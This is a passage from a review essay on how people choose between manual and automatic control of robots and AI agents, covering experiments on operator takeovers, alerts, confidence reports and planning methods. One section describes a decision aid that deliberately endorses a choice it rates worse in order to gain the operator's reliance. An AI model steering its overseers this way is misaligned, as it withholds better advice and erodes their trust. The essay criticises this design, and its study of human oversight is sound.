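Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, although this depended on their previous strategy. Those who had put most of their aircraft into attack often tried a different strategy after a final score of zero, but tended to keep the same one after a positive score. Players who had concentrated on defence changed little in either case. Players moved towards more defensive strategies after heavy losses than after large wins, but the difference was not statistically significant for milder losses and wins.

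Many players who kept the same approach to defence changed the timing of their attacks, often moving from early to late after a bad game. Attack timing had only a small effect on the score. Defence timing mattered more, and players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. Players would have gained most by overruling that adviser, but many instead went against the attack adviser's recommendation to attack early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

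The study gives more direct evidence that players changed the wrong thing than that they blamed the wrong adviser. A player might have held back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming either adviser. Players answered questions about each adviser's mistakes after each game, but Parakh and Feigh have not yet analysed the answers.

Parakh and Feigh also acknowledge that their standard for a good decision was not proven to be optimal. They identified the best defensive strategy from the scores in these games. To judge when players should have followed or overruled the advisers, they used a sequence of moves from AI agents that had trained without a human player. Those agents did not always give good advice in the actual game. Once a player departed from the sequence, the advisers suggested different moves, so players did not all face the same choices.

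The order of the games complicates the comparison between good and bad results. Most losses came in the hardest games, and an easier game followed every hard one except the last. Some players may have changed tactics because they faced a weaker enemy, not because they had just lost.

### Reading patterns into chance

People can also draw lessons from uninformative results. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) had 105 students decide how many times a simulated drone should circle each of ten road junctions to photograph the traffic. The first circuit always produced a picture worth 25 units of the experiment's currency. Each further circuit had an even chance of raising its value, first to 50, then 70, then 80, and by 5 at a time after that. Every circuit also carried a 2% risk of a crash, which ended the mission and destroyed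 a drone worth 400.

With a picture worth 50, another circuit brings an average gain of 10 and an expected loss of 8 (2% of 400). With a picture worth 70, the average gain is only 5, and the expected loss is still 8. A participant looking one circuit ahead should therefore stop at 70, whatever happened on earlier circuits.

Fifty-seven of the students saw the result of each circuit before deciding on the next. When the picture had reached 70 in each of the first three circuits, students flew past the stopping point at 70 of 84 junctions (83%), compared with 123 of the other 260 (47%). Protte and colleagues attribute the difference to the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a run of successes makes another success more likely.

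That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a streak. The 260 junctions include those where the student stopped too early, before the picture reached 70, and so could not have flown past the stopping point. Students with feedback stopped too early at 31% of junctions on average. If they did so at 80 to 110 of the 260 junctions, they flew on at 68% to 82% of the rest. The streak may therefore have had a modest effect or hardly any. The experiment gives stronger evidence that students flew too long in general.

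The stopping rule is only approximate, since a crash also ends the chance to earn money at later junctions. If those earnings are counted, even the circuit from 50 to 70 loses slightly on average at the first junction. Some students whom Protte and colleagues classed as too cautious may therefore have been right to stop, although flying on from 70 was a mistake whether or not later earnings are counted.

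Feedback still helped overall. Students who saw each result earned an average of €5.43, compared with €4.30 for those who had to plan every flight in advance, and fewer of them crashed.

Paying attention to streaks is a mistake only when the machine cannot have changed. The students knew that the chances were fixed, but an operator in the robot arena does not know whether the scanner is working. If noise lowers a robot's success rate from 90% to 60%, three failures in a row are 64 times as likely with noise as without it. If noise affects one errand in ten, three failures in a row raise the probability of noise from 10% to 88%. An operator who took over at that point would be reading the evidence correctly. Three successes in a row are much weaker evidence, because they are only about three times as likely without noise as with it.

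### Whether practice helps

Few studies follow people long enough to show whether they get better at choosing who is in control. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight members of a chess club made this choice on every turn while playing with an AI partner of intermediate strength. They either named the type of piece and let the AI move it, or let the AI name the type and made the move themselves. After some practice positions, each player completed one full game.

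Players switched roles in 133 of the 381 choices analyzed, or 35%. Nargund and colleagues describe this as inertia and suggest that having to choose a role as well as a move may have discouraged switching. In interviews, some players described fixed habits, such as always letting the AI name the piece unless they had a particular move in mind. But switching on more than a third of turns is not rare. A player who chose roles at random would switch about half the time, and keeping the same role can be right when the position has not changed much.

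Moves after a switch were slightly worse, lowering a chess program's evaluation of the position by an average of 43 hundredths of a pawn, compared with 33 for other moves. Switching may have distracted players, but they also tended to switch in more delicate positions, where mistakes are easier to make. The study had eight players and did not control when they switched, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether practice would help, since nobody played a second full game.

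Usage data from AI agents cover much longer experience, but they record what people do, not whether it was right. The Decoder reported that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more. They may have learned to do so. Anthropic describes the change as gradual and suggests that users build up trust over time, in an account reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

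The same account gives another reason for the change. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may have wanted fewer requests from the start and only later found out how to turn them off. Selection could also contribute, because people who find the agent unreliable are less likely to reach their 750th session.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that more experienced users interrupt more often, because the models improved over the same period and a better agent needs less correction. Staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions. Neither figure shows whether people intervened at the right moments, which would require knowing what the agent would have done without the interventions.

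Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It bases this partly on METR's estimate that a model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, this estimate measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Users may also have good reasons to step in that are unrelated to the agent's ability, such as changing their minds about what they want.

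Experience can teach users to check too little when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 would do damage, a user who approves 500 without reading them has a 61% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Most such users would conclude that reading is a waste of time, even though a later request could delete a database. A careful user who refuses a suspicious command usually never finds out whether it was dangerous, and so doesn't learn whether checking prevented harm.

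Many users have acted as if they had learned that lesson. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In August, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on most plans. Future data on approvals will therefore be weaker evidence of what users learn from experience, because many will never have had to choose.

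## Aids that leave the choice with the operator

Each cause of bad choices about control calls for a different kind of aid, and each aid leaves something uncorrected.

| Cause of the bad choice | Aid that could correct it | What the aid leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged ability | Figures on how well the operator and the machine perform | A preference for control |
| Preference for control | Training in when to use the machine | Wrong estimates of who is better |
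| Too little attention | Alerts, or software that picks out the robot that most needs help | The software's own mistakes about what needs help |
| Slow learning | Records pooled from many operators | Differences between operators |

Performance figures alone cannot remove a preference for control. The earlier operator succeeds on 91% of steps but believes the rate is 95%. Once they see their true rate, they know that steering by hand earns 0.1 points less per step than using a robot that succeeds on 90%. But if they also value being in control at 0.6 points per step, they still feel 0.5 points better off per step when steering, and will take over whenever more than 6 steps remain. Many people in the camouflage experiments turned down a better detector even after seeing the error counts, though scenario training made this less common.

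Pooled records from other operators solve about half of the learning problem by establishing the robot's rate. In the worked example, an operator who had to measure both drivers needed about 430 steps under each. If the robot's rate were already known, the formula would include only the operator's own term, *h*(1 − *h*), and the operator would need about 150 steps, all at the joypad. Other people's records cannot replace those steps because they show only how well the average operator drives.

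### Showing how the robot is doing

A few studies have tested how aids affect the choice between manual and automatic control. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. Falling into a crater ended the mission, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants started each mission with 5 points and lost all 5 for falling into a crater, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move they made by hand.

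Before some missions, the robot simulated the route 100 times and reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Participants did more of the driving themselves when the reported confidence was low. They also failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. Some of the improvement may have come from participants abandoning hard missions, since they gave up more often when they had a report.

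A report made before the mission can soon be out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had the robot compare its observations with the predictions of its world model. If an observation was improbable enough, the robot reran its simulations and updated the report. They tested the method on simulated and real robots but only demonstrated how a human supervisor could use it, so it is not known how much the updates improve people's choices.

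In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) instead gave operators a continuous display, a health bar borrowed from video games. The bar turned from green through amber to red as obstacles, rough ground or laser noise impaired the robot. Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while comparing pairs of solid shapes, as in Chiou and colleagues' arena.

With the bar, operators controlled the robot manually for 65% of the time it was impaired, compared with 45% without it. They took just as long to finish, and their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% to 90%. The bar therefore affected when people took control, but it seems to have taken up some of the attention it was meant to save. Several participants found the colours inaccurate, and one did not know what to do when the bar was amber.

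That confusion is understandable, because the bar measures only the robot's condition. An operator who is driving well and one distracted by another task would see the same colour, even if only the first should take over.

### Alerts learned from past missions

An alert requires less attention than a display because the operator can ignore the robot until the alert sounds. A simple system raises an alert whenever the robot stops making progress, even if the robot would soon free itself or the operator couldn't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to raise alerts only when help was likely to make a difference.

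The software takes in the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, a map of its surroundings and the time since the last alert. It then estimates how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these estimates to decide whether to raise an alert. It gains reward when an alert leads to help and new ground explored, and loses reward when the robot would have made progress without help. Jiang and colleagues trained it on records of 134 simulated missions, to which they added interventions from a model of how novices and experts help.

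Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it detected. They could respond to an alert by setting a waypoint, after which the robot resumed exploring by itself.

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
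| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

This is the best evidence that an aid can help busy operators decide when to step in. Participants said the alerts helped most while they were checking objects, which suggests the alerts made up for scarce attention. The results also show that what was learned from pooled records can apply to new people and a real robot, though most participants were novices. But nobody knows whether participants were right when they ignored alerts. The remaining 37% of learned alerts include some that people dismissed and others where their help achieved nothing.

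### Choosing which robot to control

When an operator oversees a dozen robots, even a well-timed alert may arrive at the same time as several others. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which robot an operator would choose to control given time to assess every robot. Their software learns from the operator's choices among four robots, few enough to watch at once, and uses them to predict the operator's choice among twelve.

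The software gives each robot a score, *φ*, for how much the operator would want to control it in its current state. It assumes that the operator picks robot *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^*φ*(*i*) / [e^*φ*(1) + e^*φ*(2) + … + e^*φ*(*n*)]

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator would choose them 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. A neural network learns the scores that best explain the choices the operator made.

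Comparing the robots matters because an operator can help only one at a time. A simpler program might treat every robot the operator passed over as not needing help, including the robot that scored 1, which the operator passed over only because another needed help more. In simulations with a known scoring rule, Swamy and colleagues' method picked the right robot out of twelve 79% of the time, while the simpler kind of program did so 32% of the time.

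Twelve people tested the system in a video-game world where robots had to reach a goal, avoid hazards and collect health packs. Each person first drove one robot, whose software learned to imitate them, and then managed four robots so that the system could learn their preferences. With twelve robots, the team scored significantly higher when the software chose which robot the person controlled than when the person chose. People also rated the work easier when the software chose, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9.

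In the version that produced these results, the software learned from the operator's earlier choices and then chose for them, moving them to a new robot at regular intervals. Swamy and colleagues had first tried highlighting the recommended robot and letting the operator decide, but people in that pilot found the suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching.

The method compensates for an operator's limited attention but reproduces any other fault in their judgment. An operator who needlessly takes control of robots near walls when managing four will end up doing the same when managing twelve. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's scoring rule is poor, their method can at best match it.

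Crandall and colleagues instead calculated where operators should direct their attention. In their simulated rescue mission, an operator had eight minutes to send robots into a building, help them pick up objects and get the robots out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside. In a first experiment with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Operators could have avoided the drop by leaving two robots idle, but only three operators did.

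The researchers used data from this experiment to model how robots perform with and without an operator's attention and how long operators take to choose between robots. They then searched for the best order of priorities in each minute, such as assigning goals before correcting routes. With 24 possible orders in each of eight minutes, there are about 110 billion schedules, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best schedules found so far. The model predicted that the resulting schedule would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points.

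Twelve new people tried three versions. In one they chose robots unaided, in another the software highlighted the recommended robots, and in the third the software chose for them.

| | Unaided | Recommendations | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the schedule | about 50% | about 60% | over 95% |
| Extra time per robot compared with unaided | – | about 0.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
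| Rated the worst version by | – | – | 8 of 12 people |

Scores did not differ significantly between the versions, although the model had predicted a gain. The model was built on the assumption that changing the order in which people attended to robots would not change how long they spent on each. But people who had not picked a robot themselves needed time to work out what it was doing. The original predictions were also off because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one task from 20 seconds to 15. With the new times, the model's predictions for the third version were close to the actual results.

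Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because a small change in a system can make a model wrong. Eight of the twelve people preferred the version with recommendations, and several said it drew their attention to robots they would have missed. But their scores were no better with it than with the version without advice, and twelve people are too few to rule out a useful difference in either direction. How easily the model failed therefore supports the conclusion more than people's performance with its advice does.

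Both experiments concern which robot gets the operator's attention, so they are closer to autonomy allocation than most studies of AI advice. It isn't clear why automatic selection helped in only one of them. Swamy and colleagues' software followed each person's priorities, so its selections may have been easier to understand. Their participants also only had to steer, while those in the rescue mission had to work out where a robot was going and what it still had to do.

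### Advice meant to build reliance

*A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes an aid that helps an operator assign tasks to a team, such as drones searching for a lost hiker, and takes into account that the operator may ignore its advice. The operator picks a task, the aid suggests one, and the operator then keeps the original choice or accepts the suggestion.

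The aid predicts both what the operator will pick and whether they will accept advice. If it expects them to accept, it suggests the task with the best prospects. If not, it suggests the task it expects them to have picked already, because agreement should make them more willing to listen later. The prediction of what they will pick comes from a neural network trained on earlier choices, which was right about 80% of the time. The prediction of whether they will accept comes from a version of Gao and Lee's model with an added term for agreement:

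new belief = old belief + *b*₁ × (true ability − old belief) + *A* × *b*₂ × (1 − old belief)

Here the belief is about the aid's ability, and *A* is 1 if the aid agreed with the operator and −1 if it did not. Suppose the operator's belief is 0.6, the aid's true ability is 0.8, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both 0.03. Agreement raises the belief to 0.618, and disagreement lowers it to 0.594. If the operator underestimates the aid, a disagreement can therefore lower the belief further, even when the aid is right.

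Heintzman and Williams tested the aid on simulated operators. They took the operators' initial choices from data on 926 people choosing between gambles, and used the equation to determine whether each operator accepted the advice. Operators relied on the aid 3% to 28% more than on one that always suggested the best option, and most of the largest gains came with operators who were hardest to persuade.

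This result depends on the simulation's assumption that agreement makes people rely on an aid more. The comparison also measures how often operators accepted advice, not the reward they earned. More reliance is an improvement only if operators had been relying on the aid too little. Heintzman and Williams leave to later work the case where an aid should make people rely on it less.

The method is also risky because the aid may endorse a choice it has calculated to be worse if it predicts that the operator will ignore better advice. This does no immediate harm if the prediction is right, but an operator who would have listened loses the chance to correct a mistake. An operator who discovered this policy would also have good reason to trust the aid less.

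### Narrowing the options

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the actions an AI rates as poor. The person must choose from those that remain, so the system does not rely on people accepting advice.

The AI scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The system then adds a small random boost to every score except the top one and keeps each action whose score is within *ε* of the best. If five actions score 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, an *ε* of 0.1 normally leaves the first three. An *ε* of 1 lets the person choose any action, while an *ε* near 0 forces them to take the one the AI rates best.

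The random boost makes people's average results change smoothly with *ε*, so nearby values give similar results. An algorithm can try a few widely spaced values, discard the ranges with poor results, and divide the promising ones into smaller parts. This takes fewer trials than testing every value equally often.

In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which fire spread across a forest of 100 squares. At each step they chose one burning square to extinguish. Players did best with *ε* at around 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than those without support and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone.

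The score counts squares that catch fire as losses, so these percentages can be read as reductions in damage. For every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI alone would lose about 72 and supported players about 70. Letting the AI play by itself would therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement. The two-square difference shows that people added something the AI lacked, though it may be slightly exaggerated because the same experiment was used both to find the best setting and to measure its benefit.

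The players were choosing where to fight a fire, not whether to take control. Narrowing the options would be hard to apply to taking control, because the operator has only two, manual and automatic, and removing either would leave no choice. The method could still help an operator who has already taken over, by ruling out bad ways of steering.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Trainers can teach people in advance which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong, instead of advising them on each case. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a training method based on the assumption that people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The method has them practise on examples chosen to represent the areas where the AI is strong or weak. About half of the people taught this way correctly identified where the AI failed, and their performance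 improved.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents software that finds groups of cases where the person and the AI differ in ability, and describes in plain language when to rely on the AI. It reports that an earlier scheme, in which people wrote the descriptions themselves, improved performance by 5% on a task of answering questions about a text. The researchers had artificially set the strengths and weaknesses of the AI in that task, and real AIs may fail in less clear-cut ways.

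Teaching people when a language model will fail seems to be harder. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people learned descriptions of a model's failures and then predicted whether it would get exam questions wrong. Their predictions improved in ten school and university subjects but got worse in four. To use a description, people have to recognise that a new question fits it, which is often difficult.

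The same work proposes judging such lessons by how well people predict the AI's errors, not by how accurate the person and the AI are together. This separates predicting errors from doing the task better than the machine, and an operator needs both abilities. Someone may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of law question and be no better at answering it. A lesson on when the robot's scanner fails would teach an operator when to expect trouble, but taking over would help only if the operator could steer better than the impaired robot. In the photograph experiments, people also gained less from the delegation rule because they judged their own abilities poorly.

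None of these lessons were about taking control of a moving machine. A robot operator would also have to recognise a failure as it happened, with less time to recall the training.

### Judging the adviser

An operator who misjudges the robot may misjudge the aid too. Suppose an aid's advice on whether to take over is right 80% of the time. To do better than always following it, the operator has to reject enough bad advice to outweigh the good advice they reject.

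| Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% |

With this aid, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. An operator who rejects 10% of the right advice must reject more than 40% of the wrong advice to do better than by accepting all the advice. This becomes harder as the aid becomes more accurate. At 95% accuracy, even rejecting all the wrong advice would not make up for rejecting 10% of the right advice.

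People can tell good advice from bad to some extent when they can check it themselves. When students in the camouflage experiments saw the detector's answer first, they followed it on 87% of the slides it got right and rejected it on 73% of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would be more accurate than if they always followed a detector that was right 80% of the time, but less accurate than if they always followed one that was right 90% of the time.

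The best evidence from robot missions concerns how the adviser expresses confidence. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025), 100 people drove pairs of simulated robots through a doorway and said which robot responded with less delay. After each answer, an AI adviser gave its own answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 4, and people could then change their answer. The adviser was right 70% of the time for everyone, but for some people its confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, and for others it was a poor one.

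The analysis covers the 80 people who passed checks on accuracy and attention. With the better-calibrated adviser, 43% of changes went from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. With the worse one, the figures were 28% and 26%. There are only two possible answers, so each pair should add up to 100%, and the paper does not explain why they do not. Still, people made about four good changes for each bad one with the better-calibrated adviser, and roughly equal numbers with the other. Bad advice is evidently easier to reject when the adviser is unsure of it.

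Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the person or the adviser, whichever was more confident, had always decided. When the two disagreed, this rule was significantly more accurate than people's final answers. With the better-calibrated adviser, they report 64% accuracy for the rule and 60% for people. Elsewhere they give 75% for the same rule and adviser, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The rule also depends on honest confidence ratings. An operator who wanted to keep control could claim to be certain, as some people may have done when software delegated photographs for them.

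These people judged which robot was more responsive, but did not decide who should drive it. The clearest test of that decision is the grid-world experiment, in which some participants received confidence reports chosen at random. Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Each person had only four missions with reports, so those who received random ones had little chance to discover that they were worthless. Even so, the tendency that made accurate reports useful also made false ones harmful. Operators who rely too much on a robot could easily rely too much on its confidence reports as well.

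A driver can be sensible to reject advice that is usually right. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, weigh what a driver gains if a car's suggestion is right against what they lose if it is wrong. Suppose a car's suggestions to overtake are right 80% of the time. If a safe overtake is worth 4 points to the driver and an unsafe one loses 20, following the suggestion has an average value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, so the driver does better to stay behind.

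Zhang and colleagues measured such gains and losses in a survey of 315 people, then ran two experiments with 54 people each in a driving simulator. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best available by this measure. With less time, they tended to make the same cautious choice, such as always swerving to avoid a collision, whatever the car suggested. In a trial with eight people, spoken alarms that became more urgent as drivers moved further from the best choice seemed to help but added some mental load.

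A driver with no time to weigh a suggestion may be right to choose the cautious option, but an aid that only gives advice can do little for that driver, even if the advice is accurate.

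## Systems that decide who is in control

Software that switches control by itself depends less on the operator's attention and consent than an aid that only gives advice does. In Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiments, accuracy was much higher in the calculation where the AI chose what to delegate than when people chose. But the software has to estimate how well the operator and the machine would each perform, and if those estimates are wrong, it will put the wrong one in control.

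### Planning a whole trip

Engineers often treat the allocation of control as a Markov decision process, the kind of model Kirlik used for the helicopter crews. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) starts with two such processes, one for a human operator and one for an automatic controller. Both cover the same states, but they can have different actions and different probabilities of moving between states. A third process models the operator's cognitive state, which can change with extra work or a request for attention. An algorithm can then combine the three into a single process and compute a policy that assigns control to the operator or the controller in each state.

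Suppose a trip in the robot arena has four stretches of five steps each, and control can change only at the start of a stretch. Scanner noise affects the second stretch, and the operator has to do the card task during the fourth. The success rates, effort and switching cost are the same as before.

| Stretch | Points if the robot drives | Points if the operator drives | Best total from here, robot in control on arrival | Best total from here, operator in control on arrival |
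|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear | 45 | 46.5 | 178.5 | 181.5 |
| 2. Noise | 30 | 46.5 | 132 | 135 |
| 3. Clear | 45 | 46.5 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 4. Cards | 45 | 39 | 45 | 42 |

The algorithm works backwards from the end. An operator who is driving when the fourth stretch begins should hand over, because 45 points minus 3 for switching is more than 39. An operator driving at the start of the third stretch can therefore expect 46.5 + 42 = 88.5 points by keeping control, compared with 87 by handing over immediately. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives the best policy, which is to take over at once, drive until the cards appear and then hand over.

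Someone who looked at only one stretch at a time would leave the robot in control for the first one, since taking over would gain 1.5 points but lose 3. They would finish with 177 points instead of 178.5. The planner takes over early because the noise will soon make the switch worthwhile anyway.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, point out that such planning requires a known model of how well the human and the machine perform, which may not exist or may change over time. If the planner's model did not include the cards' lowering of the operator's success rate, the planner would leave the operator driving to the end and lose 3 points. Rigter and colleagues' system learns to drive better from human demonstrations and from trial and error, so it needs less help later.

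An operator's ability can also depend on things the software cannot observe, such as fatigue or skill. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats the operator's internal state as hidden, so the software has to infer it from what it can observe.

Suppose an operator succeeds on 95% of steps when fresh and 80% when tired, and the software starts with a 20% probability that they are tired. If they then fail on two of ten steps, that probability rises to about 50%, and their expected success rate falls to about 87%. Handing over to a robot that succeeds on 90% of steps would be worthwhile if at least seven steps remained. Costen and colleagues tested their method in a simulation and a computer game, where it outperformed traditional methods of sharing control.

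### Learning what the operator will allow

A robot can also use people's responses to learn when to act alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy. The human can do the task, approve each action in advance, watch and override if necessary, or leave the robot alone. The robot learns how likely the human is to approve, refuse or override in each situation, and chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, counting the human's help.

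For example, suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 point for asking permission to open a door and 4 points for getting a person to open it. If people approve 80% of requests at this kind of door, the average penalty for asking first is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 points. If they approve only 10%, the average is 4.6, and the robot should call a person straight away. Asking first is better whenever the approval rate is above 25%.

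The human still sets the limits, because the robot must get permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current rules forbid. In simulations, a campus delivery robot sought approval for 46% of its actions on its first delivery. By delivery 150 it had stopped asking, and it did 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a human. Learning this took about 275 responses from the simulated human.

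The system can learn only what the human will accept, which may differ from what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misunderstands the robot's abilities can make the whole system less competent. If an operator wrongly believes that the robot cannot open red doors and always refuses, the robot will learn to stop requesting permission. The operator will then see no evidence against the belief, as in the hot stove effect. Automating the decision about who is in control therefore does not remove a person's misjudgment of the robot if the software learned from that person.

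Basich and colleagues also assumed a single, consistent human. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extended the model to several operators whose ability and availability vary. In one example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 points only by crossing ice, which expert operators can do but apprentices cannot. Half the time the available operator is an expert. A system that does not distinguish between them estimates that crossings succeed about half the time, so it always goes to a safer destination worth 10 points, even when an expert is available.

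They compared the methods in a simulation of a drone that photographs four places and can ask a sometimes busy operator for help.

| Method | Reward from the task | Cost of human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 263 | 241 | 22 |
| Costen and colleagues' model, with the operator's state visible | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| The same model, counting the cost of help | 228 | 52 | 175 |
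| The 2020 model | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| The 2023 model | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The 2023 model had the highest total because it requested much less help, although it scored lower on the task itself than most of the others. A rescue service that cared more about the photographs than about its operators' time might prefer a different method, or would at least have to lower the penalty for requesting help and recompute the policy. Mahmud and colleagues also assumed that the system always has correct information about the operator's state, which is reasonable for whether someone is busy but less so for whether they are tired.

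### When a takeover is worth attempting

An operator may fail to take over even when it would help. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this possibility in a framework called Flip-Team, in which the human and the machine share one goal and try to minimise a common cost. When the machine is in control, the best decision depends on four quantities:

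- *Δ* is the expected future cost with the machine in control minus the expected future cost with the human in control.
- *h* is the cost of switching for the human, such as the attention it takes.
- *a* is the cost of having the machine request the switch.
- *p* is the probability that the human takes over when the machine has not requested it.

A takeover that the human starts alone saves *p* × *Δ* on average and costs *h*, so it is worthwhile if *Δ* is at least *h*/*p*. If the machine also requests the switch, the takeover becomes certain but costs an extra *a*. That certainty is worth (1 − *p*) × *Δ*, so the human does better to act alone as long as *Δ* is no more than *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if

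*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *a*)

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. For an attentive operator with *p* = 0.7, acting alone is best when *Δ* is between 0.43 and 0.67, and a joint switch is best above 0.67. For an inattentive operator with *p* = 0.3, acting alone is never best. Human control can still be worthwhile, but only if the machine requests it.

The published rule makes the machine request a switch too early. It calls for a joint switch with the inattentive operator once *Δ* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), or 0.29, although the switch carries a penalty of *h* + *a* = 0.5. The derivation compares a joint switch with the human acting alone, but not with keeping the machine in control.

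Banik and Hovakimyan describe *p* as how likely the human is to use their authority to override, but their companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds. The second definition fits the formula better, because in the formula the human incurs *h* even if the takeover does not happen, and a human who never tried to take over would not incur it. If the human incurred *h* only when they acted, *p* would cancel out, and starting a takeover would be worthwhile whenever *Δ* was at least *h*.

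Banik and Hovakimyan tested the framework on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target altitude in three seconds. They also simulated the human, using a control program that corrected errors quickly but with more effort, and set *p* at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4 over the descent. Flip-Team had a total cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than with the simulated human always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict these results.

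A simpler rule gave control to the simulated human whenever the drone's error passed a fixed limit. Its cost was 55.3, worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the rule switched only 0.9 times per flight on average, compared with 1.8 for Flip-Team, so poor timing seems a more likely cause.

### Sharing the switch with real operators

Chiou and colleagues had more success with a rule based on errors. Their software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with that of an ideal planner, and keeps a running average of the shortfall:

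new average = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × old average

The system changes who is in control when the average shortfall in speed reaches about 0.07 metres per second, unless the robot is reversing, which often means the driver is trying to get out of a tight spot. The largest shortfall it can record is 0.1 metres per second, so it switches control only after a robot has stopped completely for about 20 updates, not after a brief pause. Chiou and colleagues chose these settings to match when operators had switched in an earlier experiment.

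In that earlier experiment, operators who could switch freely between the joypad and autonomous driving did better than operators restricted to one of them. Sixteen of the same people later tried the software in the simulated arena.

| | Only the operator could switch | Only the software could switch | Both could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course (seconds) | 418 | 392 | 374 |
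| Time per set of cards (seconds) | 40 | 33 | 35 |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 44 | 29 | 33 |
| Switches per trial | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed-initiative control was significantly faster than both human-initiative control and software-only switching. Participants had tried human-initiative control first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over it. Practice is less likely to explain the improvement over software-only switching, because the order of the mixed-initiative and software-only versions varied between participants.

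The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed-initiative control. It may have helped mainly by being available as a backup. Most participants said informally that they trusted it to keep the robot going, and one said the robot would do something useful even if they neglected it completely.

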